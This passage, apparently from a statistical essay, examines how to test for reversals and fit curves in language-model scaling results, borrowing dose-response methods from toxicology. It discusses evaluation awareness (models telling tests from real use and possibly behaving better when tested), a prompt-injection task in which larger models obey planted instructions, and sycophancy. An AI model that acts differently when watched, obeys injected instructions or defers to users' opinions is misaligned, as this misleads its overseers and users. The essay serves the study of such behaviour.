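Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task that competes with the real one. In Negation QA, a model might have to choose between "a beagle is not a type of dog" and "a beagle is not a type of pigeon". A small model can do neither task and scores around chance. A medium-sized model can link beagles to dogs but fails to account for the "not", so it gives the wrong answer and scores below chance. A large model accounts for the "not" and answers correctly.

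They call this explanation speculative and did not test it directly. It fits Hindsight Neglect well, where PaLM's accuracy starts near chance, falls to 20% and then climbs to 88%. It fits two other U-shapes less well, because the smallest model scored far above chance, with 100% on Modus Tollens and 93% on Resisting Correction. The correct answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a model that always answers yes scores 100% without reasoning.

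If a distractor is the problem, a solved example in the prompt should help a model identify the intended task. Wei and colleagues tried this "one-shot" prompting with a different, randomly chosen example for each question, and all four inverse tasks became U-shaped or flat. On Pattern Match Suppression, the largest model's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 24.4%. With one fixed example for all the questions, the largest model scored 0.2% and the task was inverse again. The shape of a scaling curve can therefore depend on which example is in the prompt.

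Performance can also improve with scale and then decline as models become more capable. In the Prompt Injection task, the model has to repeat or capitalize sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. McKenzie and colleagues found that the smallest models couldn't do the basic task. Performance improved up to about 10<sup>21</sup> operations of training compute, as models learned to copy the pattern, and then got worse as they began to obey the planted instructions. Model series that start above that amount of compute show only the decline, not the full inverted U.

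Two steady trends can combine to produce a reversal as models get larger. For example, to defer to a user's opinion, a model has to detect the opinion and then go along with it. The numbers below are invented.

| | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the user's opinion | 20% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Gives in once it has noticed | 90% | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| Gives in overall | 18% | 42% | 36% | 20% |

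Sycophancy rises with size between the two smallest models and falls between the two largest, so a study of either pair alone would correctly describe its own range but miss the reversal.

Reversals can also cancel out in an average. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, divided the 14,042 questions of the MMLU knowledge test into ten groups by difficulty and plotted the scores of 56 models. On the hardest questions, scores fell and then rose with training compute. On the easiest, they rose, fell and then rose again. The two patterns roughly offset each other at first, so the overall score stayed flat until both groups were improving, then rose sharply. When completing "heat doesn't flow from", one of the hard questions, small models gave the correct option the lowest probability and favored one that would have been right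 without the "doesn't", much as in Negation QA.

Part of this pattern may arise because Wu and Lo sorted the questions by the scores of the smaller models, whose trends they then plotted. Suppose small models begin by spreading their probabilities evenly and then grow more confident without learning anything. Questions they happen to get confidently wrong will be grouped as hard, and those they happen to get confidently right as easy, so scores on the two groups will move in opposite directions at first. Sorting doesn't so easily explain why scores on the easy questions later fell.

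A third cause is a change in the share of training runs that learn a skill. In the counting experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which repeated training many times at each size, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks got wider. Accuracy kept improving among the runs that succeeded, so the dip came from a lower chance of success. Suppose successful runs score 70%, 80% and 90% at three sizes, failed runs score zero, and the chance of success is 80%, 40% and 70%. The averages are then 56%, 32% and 63%. With one run per size, researchers would see only a success or a failure at each size and could not tell a lower chance of success from a real loss of ability.

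### The evaluation-awareness dispute

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will seem safer than it is, so people want to know whether this ability grows with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that it does, following a power law across four model families. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, June 2026) replied that a universal power law does not hold within families.

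Both studies used a probe, a simple measurement of a model's internal activity. To build it, the researchers took 203 pairs of contrasting prompts, one suggesting a test and the other ordinary use, and calculated the difference between the model's average activity on the two kinds. They then used the probe to score 400 other prompts and calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. They repeated this at every layer of the model and used the best layer.

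Chaudhary and colleagues report testing 15 models in their 2025 paper, but they list only ten across the four families: five of Gemma 3, two of Phi-3, two of Llama 3.1 and one of GPT-OSS. They left Qwen 2.5 out of the main analysis, citing unusual results and reports that its training data included some benchmarks. In their appendix, Qwen's probe scores do not rise with model size. Leaving out a family partly because of its results makes a trend look more universal than it is. They also treated similar oddities differently. The probe worked best at layer 2 in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and at layer 3 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, but they kept Gemma in the main analysis.

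Manek tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. These are the results for Qwen:

| Parameters (billions) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe AUROC | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.792 | 0.690 | 0.754 | 0.730 |
| Accuracy when asked directly | 56.0% | 49.2% | 47.5% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 58.8% |

The probe scores rise, drop at 7 billion parameters, and then partly recover. For the second row, the models had to say whether each prompt came from a test. The two models with the highest probe scores did worst on this measure, so the trend also depends on whether evaluation awareness means having the information internally or being able to report it.

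Manek also checked whether Qwen had memorized the benchmark. In one check, Manek gave models the first 60% of a question to continue, and no family's continuations were noticeably closer to the original wording than the others'. In the other, the benchmark's text was harder for every model to predict than similar text, the opposite of what memorization would produce. These checks weaken the case for excluding Qwen, though they can't rule out that its training data included text about AI evaluations more generally.

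The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Neither found a steady rise in Qwen 2.5, and they have no other models in common. They also scored awareness differently. Chaudhary and colleagues used the AUROC's distance from 0.5, so 0.2 counts as much as 0.8. Manek took the highest AUROC across layers, so a layer at 0.2 would not count, even though it separates the prompts as well as a layer at 0.8 does, with the labels reversed. If this happened in the larger models, Manek's scores would understate their awareness.

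Six sizes are also too few to rule out a modest rise. A straight line fitted to the Qwen probe scores has a slope of −0.008 per tenfold increase in size, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.08. The drop from 3 to 7 billion parameters is roughly three times the error expected from the choice of prompts, so it is probably real for these two models, though it might not appear in other training runs.

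In Gemma 2, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. The slope test gives p = 0.01, but only because the three points lie so close to a straight line that the test estimates the noise at about 0.002, less than a tenth of the error from the prompts alone. If the noise is as large as the scatter in Qwen, 0.047, the slope is 2.6 standard errors from zero and just misses significance. These results suggest a decline in Gemma 2, which is hard to reconcile with a power law that rises in every family.

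A third study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), found that the ability to classify conversations as tests or real use improved only slightly with model size. Across 37 open models from seven families, AUROC rose by about 0.07 per tenfold increase in size. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family. Some of the measured ability came from cues in the prompts' format rather than awareness of being tested. When the researchers used prompts whose format no longer revealed the answer, one 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

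The three studies make a common power law unlikely, but they do not rule out a weak average rise with large differences between families. In September 2026, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* still cited the original claim as an established result.

### Three sizes out of six

Most studies would not have tested all six Qwen models. There are 20 ways to choose three of them, and the apparent trend depends on the choice.

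| Pattern across the three sizes | Choices out of 20 | Expected if order were random | Choices if the 1.5B and 3B scores were swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 1 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Falls | 2 | 3.3 | 5 |
| Peaks in the middle | 11 | 6.7 | 9 |
| Dips in the middle | 6 | 6.7 | 6 |

The trend rises across the models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and falls across those with 3, 14 and 32 billion. A researcher who wanted the widest range might test the 0.5, 3 and 32 billion models and find a peak, but replacing the 3 billion model with the 7 billion one would produce a dip.

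Three of the 11 peaks and the only rise depend on the difference of 0.001 between the scores at 1.5 billion parameters (0.791) and 3 billion (0.792). This difference is far smaller than the error from the prompts, about 0.02. The three peaks come from combining these two models with any larger one. If the two scores were swapped, those peaks would become falls and the rise would become a peak.

With only two sizes, the shape disappears altogether. Of the 15 possible pairs of Qwen models, 7 rise and 8 fall.

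*The Ignition Index* (2026), which measures how abruptly information becomes readable from one layer of a model to the next, reports a consistent "peak-then-decline" pattern with size across four families. GPT-2 was tested at three sizes and Pythia at four, and both peaked below their largest size. Gemma 2 and Mamba were tested at only two sizes each, which can show a decline but not a peak. If size had no effect, the largest model would still miss the top score in all four families one time in eight (1/2 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4).

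### Testing for a reversal

A reversal needs more evidence than a trend because noise produces reversals more easily. The table gives the chance that a random ordering of the results changes direction exactly once.

| Sizes | U or inverted U, turning anywhere | Inverted U predicted, turning anywhere | Inverted U predicted, with its peak at a chosen middle size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
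| 4 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 8 |
| 5 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 20 |
| 6 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 72 |
| 7 | 1 in 41 | 1 in 81 | 1 in 252 |

If researchers predict an inverted U but not where it peaks, even a perfect inverted U needs six model sizes to be significant at the 5% level. If they also don't predict whether the curve will be a U or an inverted U, they need seven.

Statisticians use the term "umbrella alternative" for a trend that rises to a peak and then falls. The Mack–Wolfe test for this pattern extends the pair counting used in the Jonckheere–Terpstra test. The analyst counts the pairs up to the peak in which the larger model scores higher, and the pairs from the peak onward in which it scores lower. With the peak set at 3 billion parameters, 7 of the 9 relevant pairs of Qwen probe scores fit the pattern. Even if the analyst had chosen that peak before seeing the scores, a random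 ordering would fit at least this well 18% of the time. Choosing it afterward weakens the evidence further.

A behavior that rises steeply and then levels off can also pass the umbrella test, because the test only compares the data with a flat line. Evidence of a reversal must also rule out a trend that continues or levels off without reversing.

Many researchers fit a quadratic curve, y = a + bx + cx², and claim a U-shape if c differs significantly from zero. This test detects bending, but a curve can bend without changing direction. *Two Lines* (2018) points out that in some situations the test can misclassify the logarithm as U-shaped 100% of the time, even though the logarithm always rises, only more and more slowly.

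A short model series can have the same problem. Suppose a behavior's rate at six evenly spaced sizes is 20%, 45%, 55%, 59%, 61% and 62%. The rate rises at every step, but the fitted quadratic peaks near the fifth size and falls from 63% there to 60% at the sixth, and the squared term is significant (p = 0.02). The curve falls because a quadratic that bends sharply enough to follow the early jump can't level off afterward.

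Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, found this error in a published study of 188 workers, which concluded that people are most creative with moderate use of AI. The squared term was significant, but 38% of the workers were near the bottom of the seven-point scale of AI use and fewer than 10% were near the top, so the steep rise among light users determined the shape of the whole curve. When Simonsohn removed the light users, the fitted curve no longer declined among heavy users, even though their data had not changed.

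*With or Without U?* proposes a stricter test than the usual check of the squared term. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, objects that such refinements still work only if the true curve is quadratic, and proposes fitting one straight line to the low values and another to the high values. The test finds a U-shape only if the slopes have opposite signs and are each significant. The lines don't have to meet, because each only estimates the average slope on its side. A procedure Simonsohn calls "Robin Hood" sets the break between them to strengthen the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one. On the creativity data, this test gave p = 0.81.

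The two-lines test is a good standard of evidence, but few model series are long enough for it. Fitting two lines takes four parameters, so six sizes leave two degrees of freedom and a critical t of 4.3, and four sizes leave none. After a reader showed that false positives could reach about 20% when one side was noisier than the other, Simonsohn switched to standard errors that allow for unequal noise, but these are unreliable with only a few points. Researchers with a short series need repeated training runs or an outside estimate of the noise. If they know that each result has a standard deviation of 3 points, they can test the changes between adjacent sizes directly, and the rise and the fall must each exceed 8.3 points.

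### What toxicologists ask for

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has had to decide when to believe a dose-response curve that changes direction. More, Benford and colleagues (2021), in *Opinion on the impact of non-monotonic dose responses*, set out its approach. They started from a review of published animal studies with apparent reversals, limited to data sets with at least five dose groups. Four sizes of PaLM would not have qualified. The reviewers put six questions to each data set, and "no" counted in favor of a real reversal every time:

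1. Could random variation around a flat line explain it?
2. Could random variation around a steady rise or fall explain it?
3. Could a single outlying dose group explain it?
4. Is the effect in one of the two directions smaller than 5%?
5. Is the curve implausibly steep?
6. Does the curve have more or fewer than two directions?

Only 10 of the 179 data sets passed all six questions. In most of the rest, a single outlying dose group was the likely cause. All six of PaLM's U-shapes would fail the question about outliers, since removing one model leaves no U. The Qwen probe scores would fail the sixth question because they change direction three times. Without the 7-billion-parameter model, they would rise to a peak and then fall.

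A reversal can fail one question and still be judged plausible. In three studies of caffeine in mice and rats, moderate doses made the animals more active but the highest doses did not. The reviewers thought a single dose group could explain the pattern in each study, but More and colleagues accepted it as plausible. Moderate doses stimulate the animals by blocking a particular receptor in the brain, while high doses also act on other targets. Conversely, More and colleagues rejected two reversals that had passed five questions.

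More and colleagues also concluded that no statistical method for detecting these reversals is a gold standard. A second team had resampled each experiment thousands of times and counted how often the curve reversed. For the birth weight of rodents exposed to bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, the estimated probability of an inverted U was 59% with one version of this method and 46% with another. The animals' weights showed no such pattern at later ages, so More and colleagues suspected a chance finding.

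Before accepting that a dose-response curve reverses, toxicologists ask for support from further experiments, a plausible mechanism, and enough well-spaced doses in the region where the curve may turn. They are mainly concerned with reversals at low doses, because regulators set the safe limit from the lowest doses that cause harm, and a reversal at high doses usually doesn't affect it. In a series of models, reversals at the largest sizes matter most, and the evidence for these is also the most likely to come from a single model.

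Researchers can also look for a mechanism in models, for example by giving the four PaLM models the Negation QA questions without the added "not". If the distractor explanation is correct, accuracy on these plain questions should rise between 8 and 62 billion parameters, where accuracy on the negated ones fell from 46% to 29%. Wei and colleagues caution that such a test would be imperfect, because learning one task may improve performance on the other as well as interfere with it.

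## Fitting a curve and putting bounds on it

A trend test can show that a behavior changes with model size, but researchers need a curve to estimate how much it changes or what a model between two tested sizes would do. Several curves usually fit the results from a handful of models about equally well, so the choice of curve is partly an assumption, and the bounds have to account for uncertainty about that choice.

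### Candidate curves

In these formulas, N is the number of parameters in billions, x is the base-10 logarithm of N, and y is the behavior. The other letters are values that the analyst estimates from the data.

| Curve | Formula | Values to fit | Shape on a logarithmic size axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bx | 2 | Same change with every tenfold increase |
| Logistic | 100% / (1 + e<sup>−(a + bx)</sup>) | 2 | S-shaped, always between 0% and 100% |
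| Power law with a floor | c + aN<sup>−b</sup> | 3 | Falls steeply, then levels off at c |
| Emax | a + bN / (c + N) | 3 | S-shaped, from a to a + b, halfway at size c |
| Hill | a + bN<sup>h</sup> / (c<sup>h</sup> + N<sup>h</sup>) | 4 | Like Emax, but as steep or gentle as h makes it |
| Quadratic | a + bx + cx² | 3 | Bends, and reverses direction somewhere |
| Broken power law | c + aN<sup>−b</sup>(1 + (N/d)<sup>1/f</sup>)<sup>−gf</sup> | 6 | Changes from one power law to another around size d |

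Hagemann and Möllenhoff list linear, quadratic, Emax and Hill curves among the usual choices in dose-response work. A logistic curve is useful for rates because it can't predict a negative percentage, though its slope describes changes in odds instead of percentage points. When the curve is fitted to the six vision-language models in *SycoPhantasy*, the slope, b, is −0.91, so each tenfold increase in size multiplies the odds of a sycophantic rating by e<sup>−0.91</sup>, or 0.40. To avoid pseudoreplication, the analyst has to enter one rate per model instead of a separate result for every prompt.

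A curve with three values to fit passes exactly through three points, barring a few arrangements that its shape can't produce. Suppose models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters show a behavior on 20%, 30% and 35% of prompts. All three of these curves fit perfectly:

- the quadratic 20 + 12.5x − 2.5x², which peaks at about 316 billion parameters and then falls
- the power law 40 − 20N<sup>−0.301</sup>, which rises toward a ceiling of 40%
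- the Emax curve 16.2 + 19.5N / (4.2 + N), which levels off just below 36%

The three curves predict 25.4%, 25.6% and 24.4% at 3 billion parameters, so the choice between them matters little within the tested range. They make different predictions for larger models, and the data give no basis for choosing one. Each curve fits three parameters to three results, so it has an R² of 1 and zero degrees of freedom, and no interval of any kind can be computed. A paper that reports such a fit has only restated its three results in another form.

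### Choosing between curves by formula

Analysts often let an information criterion choose the curve. The most common, AIC (the Akaike information criterion), rewards a close fit and charges for each fitted value:

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2K

Here n is the number of points and RSS is the sum of squared gaps between the points and the curve. K is the number of fitted parameters, including the size of the noise, so it is 3 for a straight line and 4 for a quadratic. A lower AIC is better. A curve that passes through every point has an RSS of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so with three sizes a three-parameter curve, such as a quadratic, always has the lowest AIC.

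AIC relies on an approximation that holds for large samples. Its small-sample version, AICc, adds a further penalty of 2K(K + 1) / (n − K − 1). For a straight line on four points, the denominator is 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, so AICc is undefined. On three points the denominator is −1, so the added penalty is negative. The table shows how many times smaller the RSS must be for a quadratic to score better than a line on each criterion.

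| Sizes | AIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | Undefined for the line |
| 5 | 1.5 | Undefined for the quadratic |
| 6 | 1.4 | 148 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 3.2 |

With six sizes, the two criteria behave in almost opposite ways. If the true trend is a straight line with bell-curve noise, AIC will still choose the quadratic in about 36% of studies. AICc will choose it in only about one study in 4,000, but it will also miss nearly every real bend. Adding a seventh model lowers the AICc requirement from 148-fold to 7.4-fold, and one more model should not change the standard of evidence that much. BIC, another popular criterion, penalizes each fitted parameter by ln(n) instead of 2. For six points ln(n) is 1.8, so BIC is slightly more lenient than AIC here, despite its reputation for strictness.

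Hagemann and Möllenhoff also object that selecting one curve is unstable, since a small change in the data can change which curve is selected and therefore every later result. They propose averaging the curves instead, with each weighted in proportion to e<sup>−AIC/2</sup>. Once the trend test in MCP-Mod has passed, its modeling step can likewise either select one curve or average several.

### One model with nearly all the leverage

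Leverage measures how strongly a point's position on the size axis lets it pull the fitted line. For a straight line it is

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average log size and the sum runs over all the models. If a model's result moved by one percentage point, the line at that size would move by h points. The leverages of all the models add up to the number of fitted values, which is two for a line. In *SycoPhantasy*, the smallest model, LFM2-VL, has 0.45 billion parameters and the other five have between 4 and 8 billion. LFM2-VL's leverage is 0.94, and no other model's is above 0.27.

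| | All six models | Without LFM2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold slope (percentage points) | −11.5 | −12.3 |
| 95% confidence interval | −15.9 to −7.0 | −34 to +10 |
| Correlation with log size | −0.96 | −0.71 |
| p-value | 0.002 | 0.18 |

Leaving out LFM2-VL hardly changes the slope, but this adds little support for the trend. A line through the other five models predicts a rate of 23.2% at 0.45 billion parameters, and LFM2-VL's actual rate was 22.3%. However, the prediction interval at that size, the range in which one new model should fall, runs from below zero to 49%, so almost any result from LFM2-VL would have agreed with the other five.

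Shah and colleagues write that model size explains 92.7% of the variance in sycophancy rates across six models. Giving LFM2-VL its own rate and the other five models their average, with no slope, already explains 85%. Since each model also comes from a different developer, the slope mostly reflects the difference between Liquid AI's LFM2-VL and five models from other developers.

High leverage also makes errors hard to see. Suppose another training run of LFM2-VL had given 17.3% instead of 22.3%. The slope would have been −7.3 instead of −11.5, but the estimated noise would have grown only from 1.7 to 1.8 points, because the line would have moved down with the point. The same 5-point error in a model with low leverage would leave a visible gap between the point and the line. Analysts who look for outliers by their distance from the line will miss the point that affects the fit most.

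Shah and colleagues advise people who need reliable ratings to prefer models with at least 7 billion parameters. The contrast with LFM2-VL supports avoiding that particular model. But between 4 and 8 billion parameters, where most choices would depend on the advice, the interval includes a steep fall, no change and a moderate rise.

Taken at face value, the line through all six models gives usable bounds inside the tested range. At 2 billion parameters it predicts a rate of 14.9%. The confidence interval for the line itself runs from 12.6% to 17.2%. The prediction interval for a single new model is wider, from 9.7% to 20.1%, because it also includes that model's scatter around the line. Both intervals assume that the trend is straight across a gap where nobody tested a model.

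### A power law in Pythia

The Pythia models make a better-spaced series, and they share one design and one set of training data. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used six of them to study how models learn that some sentences are unacceptable. English speakers say "She donated the paintings to the museum" but not "She donated the museum the paintings". According to one theory, statistical preemption, people learn to avoid the second form because they keep hearing the first where the second could have been used.

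For each of 80 verbs, Guo and colleagues measured how much higher a model's surprisal was for the rarer form than for the usual one. They then correlated these differences with people's preferences between the forms.

| Parameters (billions) | 0.16 | 0.41 | 1 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human judgments | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

They fit a power law with a constant, aN<sup>b</sup> + c, and report an exponent b of 0.092 (interval 0.071 to 0.113) and an R² of 0.993, adjusted for the number of fitted parameters. They conclude that sensitivity to preemption follows a power law with diminishing returns.

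The correlations show diminishing returns, but they don't fit that exponent. On a logarithmic axis, a rising power law with a positive exponent gets steeper with size, whereas the correlations flatten, rising by 0.22 per tenfold increase in size between the two smallest models and by 0.06 between 2.8 and 12 billion parameters. With b fixed at 0.092, the best fit to the six values has an ordinary R² of 0.91, worse than the 0.94 of a straight line. A curve with a ceiling, 0.84 − 0.15N<sup>−0.4</sup>, reaches 0.997. Its adjusted R² is 0.994, nearly the figure in the paper, so the reported exponent may be an error.

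Guo and colleagues refitted the curve leaving out each model in turn, and the exponent stayed between 0.079 and 0.102. This is a sensible way to check whether any single model strongly affects the exponent, but it can't show whether the formula is wrong, because every refit uses the same one.

The choice of criterion also matters here. The curve with a ceiling has an RSS about 19 times smaller than the line's. An ordinary F-test, which compares the improvement with the remaining scatter, gives a p-value of about 0.005 for the bend. AIC, which Guo and colleagues used, favors a bent curve over a line. Under AICc, the RSS would have to be 148 times smaller to justify the bend, so the line would be selected even though the bend is probably real in these six models.

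The direction of the trend is much more secure than in *SycoPhantasy*. The largest leverage in the series is 0.54, about what any six evenly spaced sizes would give. Without the smallest model, the slope falls from 0.13 to 0.11 per tenfold increase in model size. Its 95% interval is then 0.06 to 0.16, still well above zero.

### How toxicologists use a benchmark dose

Regulators once relied mainly on the highest tested dose at which animals did not differ significantly from the control group. Aerts, Kremer and colleagues (2026) object in *A new bayesian framework for dose-response modelling and benchmark dose determination* that the result must be one of the tested doses, so it depends on how those doses were spaced, and that the method ignores the shape of the response. They add that experiments with few animals make higher doses look safe because they detect fewer significant differences.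 A statement that some behavior "first appears at 70 billion parameters" has the same problems if it means only that 70 billion was the smallest tested size with a significant difference.

The benchmark dose is instead estimated from fitted curves. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) sets out EFSA's procedure. The assessor first chooses how large a change counts, called the benchmark response. The assessor then fits a standard set of curves, averages them, weighting each by its probability given the data, and reports a lower and an upper bound on the dose that produces the chosen change. The lower bound is the candidate starting point for a safe limit. The ratio of the two bounds shows how precise the estimate is.

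The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) follows similar steps but leaves more to the assessor. *Modeling Data in BMDS Online*, EPA's guide to its benchmark-dose software, gives a default benchmark response of 10% extra risk for yes-or-no outcomes. By default, the software fits each curve separately by maximum likelihood, and the user can add Bayesian averaging. EPA's *Draft Benchmark Dose Modeling Results for o-Dichlorobenzene* (2026) uses the same 10% for nasal damage in male mice.

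A benchmark response of 10% usually lies close enough to the data for different methods to give similar answers. *Benchmark Dose Estimation using a Family of Link Functions* (Das, 2016) compares several methods on one study of lung tumors in rats that breathed 1-bromopropane, a solvent, at up to 250 parts per million. For 10% extra risk, the estimated doses range from 51 to 97 parts per million. For 1%, they range from 1.1 to 8.6, an eightfold difference, and their lower bounds differ by a factor of more than 50.

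### What averaging can and can't fix

Even at 10%, relying on a single curve can be misleading. *Bayesian Model-Averaged Benchmark Dose Analysis Via Reparameterized Quantal-Response Models* (Fang, Piegorsch and colleagues, 2014) fitted eight standard curves to lung tumor data from mice that breathed cumene. The estimated benchmark concentrations ranged from 18 to 76 parts per million. The curve that gave 76 fitted so badly that it had almost no weight in the average. Three curves, with estimates of 18, 30 and 31, together had 95% of the weight. The weighted average was 27, with a lower bound of 15.

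Fang and colleagues also simulated experiments in which they knew the true curve. Bounds from a single wrong curve often lay well above the true benchmark dose, and an analyst could not have told from any pattern which curves to distrust. Raising the number of animals from 50 to 1,000 per dose did not solve this, because more data only make an estimate from the wrong curve more precise. The averaged bounds performed reasonably well. Fang and colleagues also cite earlier simulations in which AIC selected a wrong curve almost as often as a right one, in experiments with far more independent units than any model series has.

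Averaging works only if some curve in the set resembles the true curve. In one of Das's simulations none did, and the averaged estimate of the dose that causes 1% extra risk was typically about 6 times too high with 25 animals per dose and about 13 times too high with 100. Das's more flexible method did much better, but it had an advantage because Das had generated the data from that method's own family of curves.

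Calculating the weights involves an integral that software can only approximate. Minewaki, Ohigashi and Sozu (2024), in *Evaluating marginal likelihood approximations of dose-response relationship models*, tried five approximations on four real data sets and found that the choice of approximation could change the weights and therefore the benchmark doses. Bridge sampling, a slow simulation method, was the most accurate.

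The standard set of curves also needs changing before anyone applies it to language models. For yes-or-no outcomes, EFSA's software assumes that every animal would respond at a high enough dose, because its developers consider a plateau below 100% biologically implausible. There is no similar reason to expect sycophancy to approach 100%, or zero, as models grow.

### A benchmark size

The equivalent for a model series is a benchmark size, such as the size at which the fitted rate differs by 10 percentage points from its value at the smallest size tested. Percentage points are a better unit here than extra risk, which measures only increases. EFSA's guidance also covers animal studies that, like a model series, lack a control group.

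For a straight line with slope b, the rate changes by 10 points after 10/|b| tenfold steps in model size. In *SycoPhantasy*, that is 10/11.5, or 0.87 of a step, from 0.45 billion to about 3.3 billion parameters. The table adds four other curves, all fitted by least squares, with weights based on AIC.

| Curve | RSS | Size at which the rate has fallen 10 points (billions) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
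| Straight line | 11.4 | 3.3 | 32% |
| Logistic | 12.8 | 2.7 | 23% |
| Power law with its floor at zero | 13.2 | 2.6 | 21% |
| Emax | 11.3 | 3.6 | 12% |
| Quadratic | 11.4 | 3.5 | 12% |

The weighted average is 3.1 billion. With AICc, the two curves with three fitted values would get almost no weight, and the average would be 3.0 billion. The curves agree so well partly because all five change gradually. No tested model lies between 0.45 and 4 billion parameters, so a Hill curve that drops suddenly anywhere in that gap would also fit the data. This possibility won't be visible in any set of smooth curves, so the analyst should state it next to the estimate.

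These data tell us little about the curve's shape. The coefficient c sets the quadratic's bend. Its fitted value is −0.7, which is practically a straight line, but its 95% interval runs from about −22 to 21. With c at 21, the curve would fall steeply at first and then turn upward within the tested range.

Which bound on a benchmark size matters depends on how the size will be used. Toxicologists use the lower bound on a dose to guard against harm, and the lower bound is also the cautious choice for a harmful behavior that grows with model size. But a developer who wants a model large enough for sycophancy to have fallen by 10 points needs the upper bound. The straight line gives an estimate of 3.3 billion parameters for that size, and converting the two ends of the slope's interval gives a range of 1.9 to 12 billion. The upper bound is larger than any model in the study.

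The ratio of these bounds is 6.3, within the limit of 50 that Aerts and colleagues use for an acceptable estimate. That limit is far too loose for this series, because its largest model is only 18 times the size of its smallest.

### Four ways to calculate the bounds

The conversion from the slope's interval is exact for a straight line with independent, bell-shaped noise of equal size. Other curves have no exact method, and software usually offers one of these:

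- **Delta method.** The analyst approximates the benchmark's standard error from the slope's. For 10/|b| it is 10 × SE/b². The interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.
- **Profile likelihood.** The analyst tries many values of the slope or the benchmark, refits everything else for each, and keeps the values whose fit is not much worse than the best one.
- **Parametric bootstrap.** A program simulates perhaps 1,000 new data sets from the fitted curve, refits each and takes the middle 95% of the results.
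- **Bayesian interval.** The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for each unknown value before seeing the data, and updates it with the results.

The next table applies the exact conversion and the three non-Bayesian methods to the benchmark size in *SycoPhantasy*. The last three columns show how often each method's nominal 95% interval for the slope would contain the true slope if the sizes followed a straight line.

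| Method | Benchmark size (billions) | 3 sizes | 4 sizes | 6 sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conversion | 1.9 to 12.0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Delta method, or ±1.96 standard errors for the slope | 1.9 to 5.8 | 70% | 81% | 88% |
| Profile likelihood with the usual cutoff | 2.2 to 6.9 | 65% | 79% | 87% |
| Parametric bootstrap with maximum-likelihood noise | 2.3 to 6.0 | 54% | 70% | 82% |

The three approximate methods give bounds that are too narrow because they treat the estimated noise as the true value. The bootstrap is worst because its maximum-likelihood estimate of the noise divides by the number of points instead of the degrees of freedom, which makes the estimate too small. Simulating more data sets doesn't help, since each one uses the same underestimate.

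Das's simulations seem to contradict this. Das compared 95% lower bounds in 36 combinations of true curve, benchmark response and number of animals, always with four doses. Bounds from profile likelihood (which Das calls the likelihood-ratio method) contained the true dose at least 97% of the time in every case. The bootstrap fell short in seven cases, and in the worst of them its bounds contained the true dose only 68% of the time. A method that assumes the estimates roughly follow a bell curve, a relative of the delta method, fell to 91% at its worst. But Das's simulated experiments had 25 to 100 animals at each dose, and the noise in a count of independent animals can be calculated from the count itself. With one model per size, the analyst has to estimate the noise from the scatter, so profile likelihood's good performance does not carry over.

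The usual cutoff for profile likelihood comes from a large-sample approximation, but the analyst can easily replace it with one based on the t-distribution for the available degrees of freedom. This gives the exact interval for a straight line and usually a good approximation for other curves.

Another advantage of profile likelihood is that it can show when there is no upper bound, while the delta method always returns two finite bounds. Without LFM2-VL, the slope's interval includes zero, so the rate might never fall by 10 points. From a starting size of 4 billion parameters, the estimated benchmark size is 26 billion, and profile likelihood gives a lower bound of 7.8 billion and no upper bound. The delta method, even with the correct t multiplier, gives a range from 0.9 billion to about 770 billion, and the lower end of that range is below the starting size.

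A bootstrap that resamples the models themselves has the leverage problem. About a third of the resamples from *SycoPhantasy* leave out LFM2-VL, and their slopes come entirely from the cluster between 4 and 8 billion parameters. The resulting distribution mixes slopes fitted with LFM2-VL and slopes fitted without it, which can be very different. In a small toxicology data set, Aerts and colleagues found that bootstrap bounds on the benchmark dose shifted considerably with the number of simulated data sets. One widely used program defaults to 200, while EFSA has recommended at least 1,000.

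Aerts and colleagues favor Bayesian intervals, which remained stable on that data set. In simulations based on a study of bisphenol A, 83% of their Bayesian estimates had an upper bound less than 50 times the lower one, compared with 3% of estimates from the older method. These percentages measure how narrow the intervals were, and narrower intervals are better only if they still contain the true value often enough. Some of the extra precision comes from the priors, which keep poorly determined values, such as the steepness of the curve, within plausible limits.

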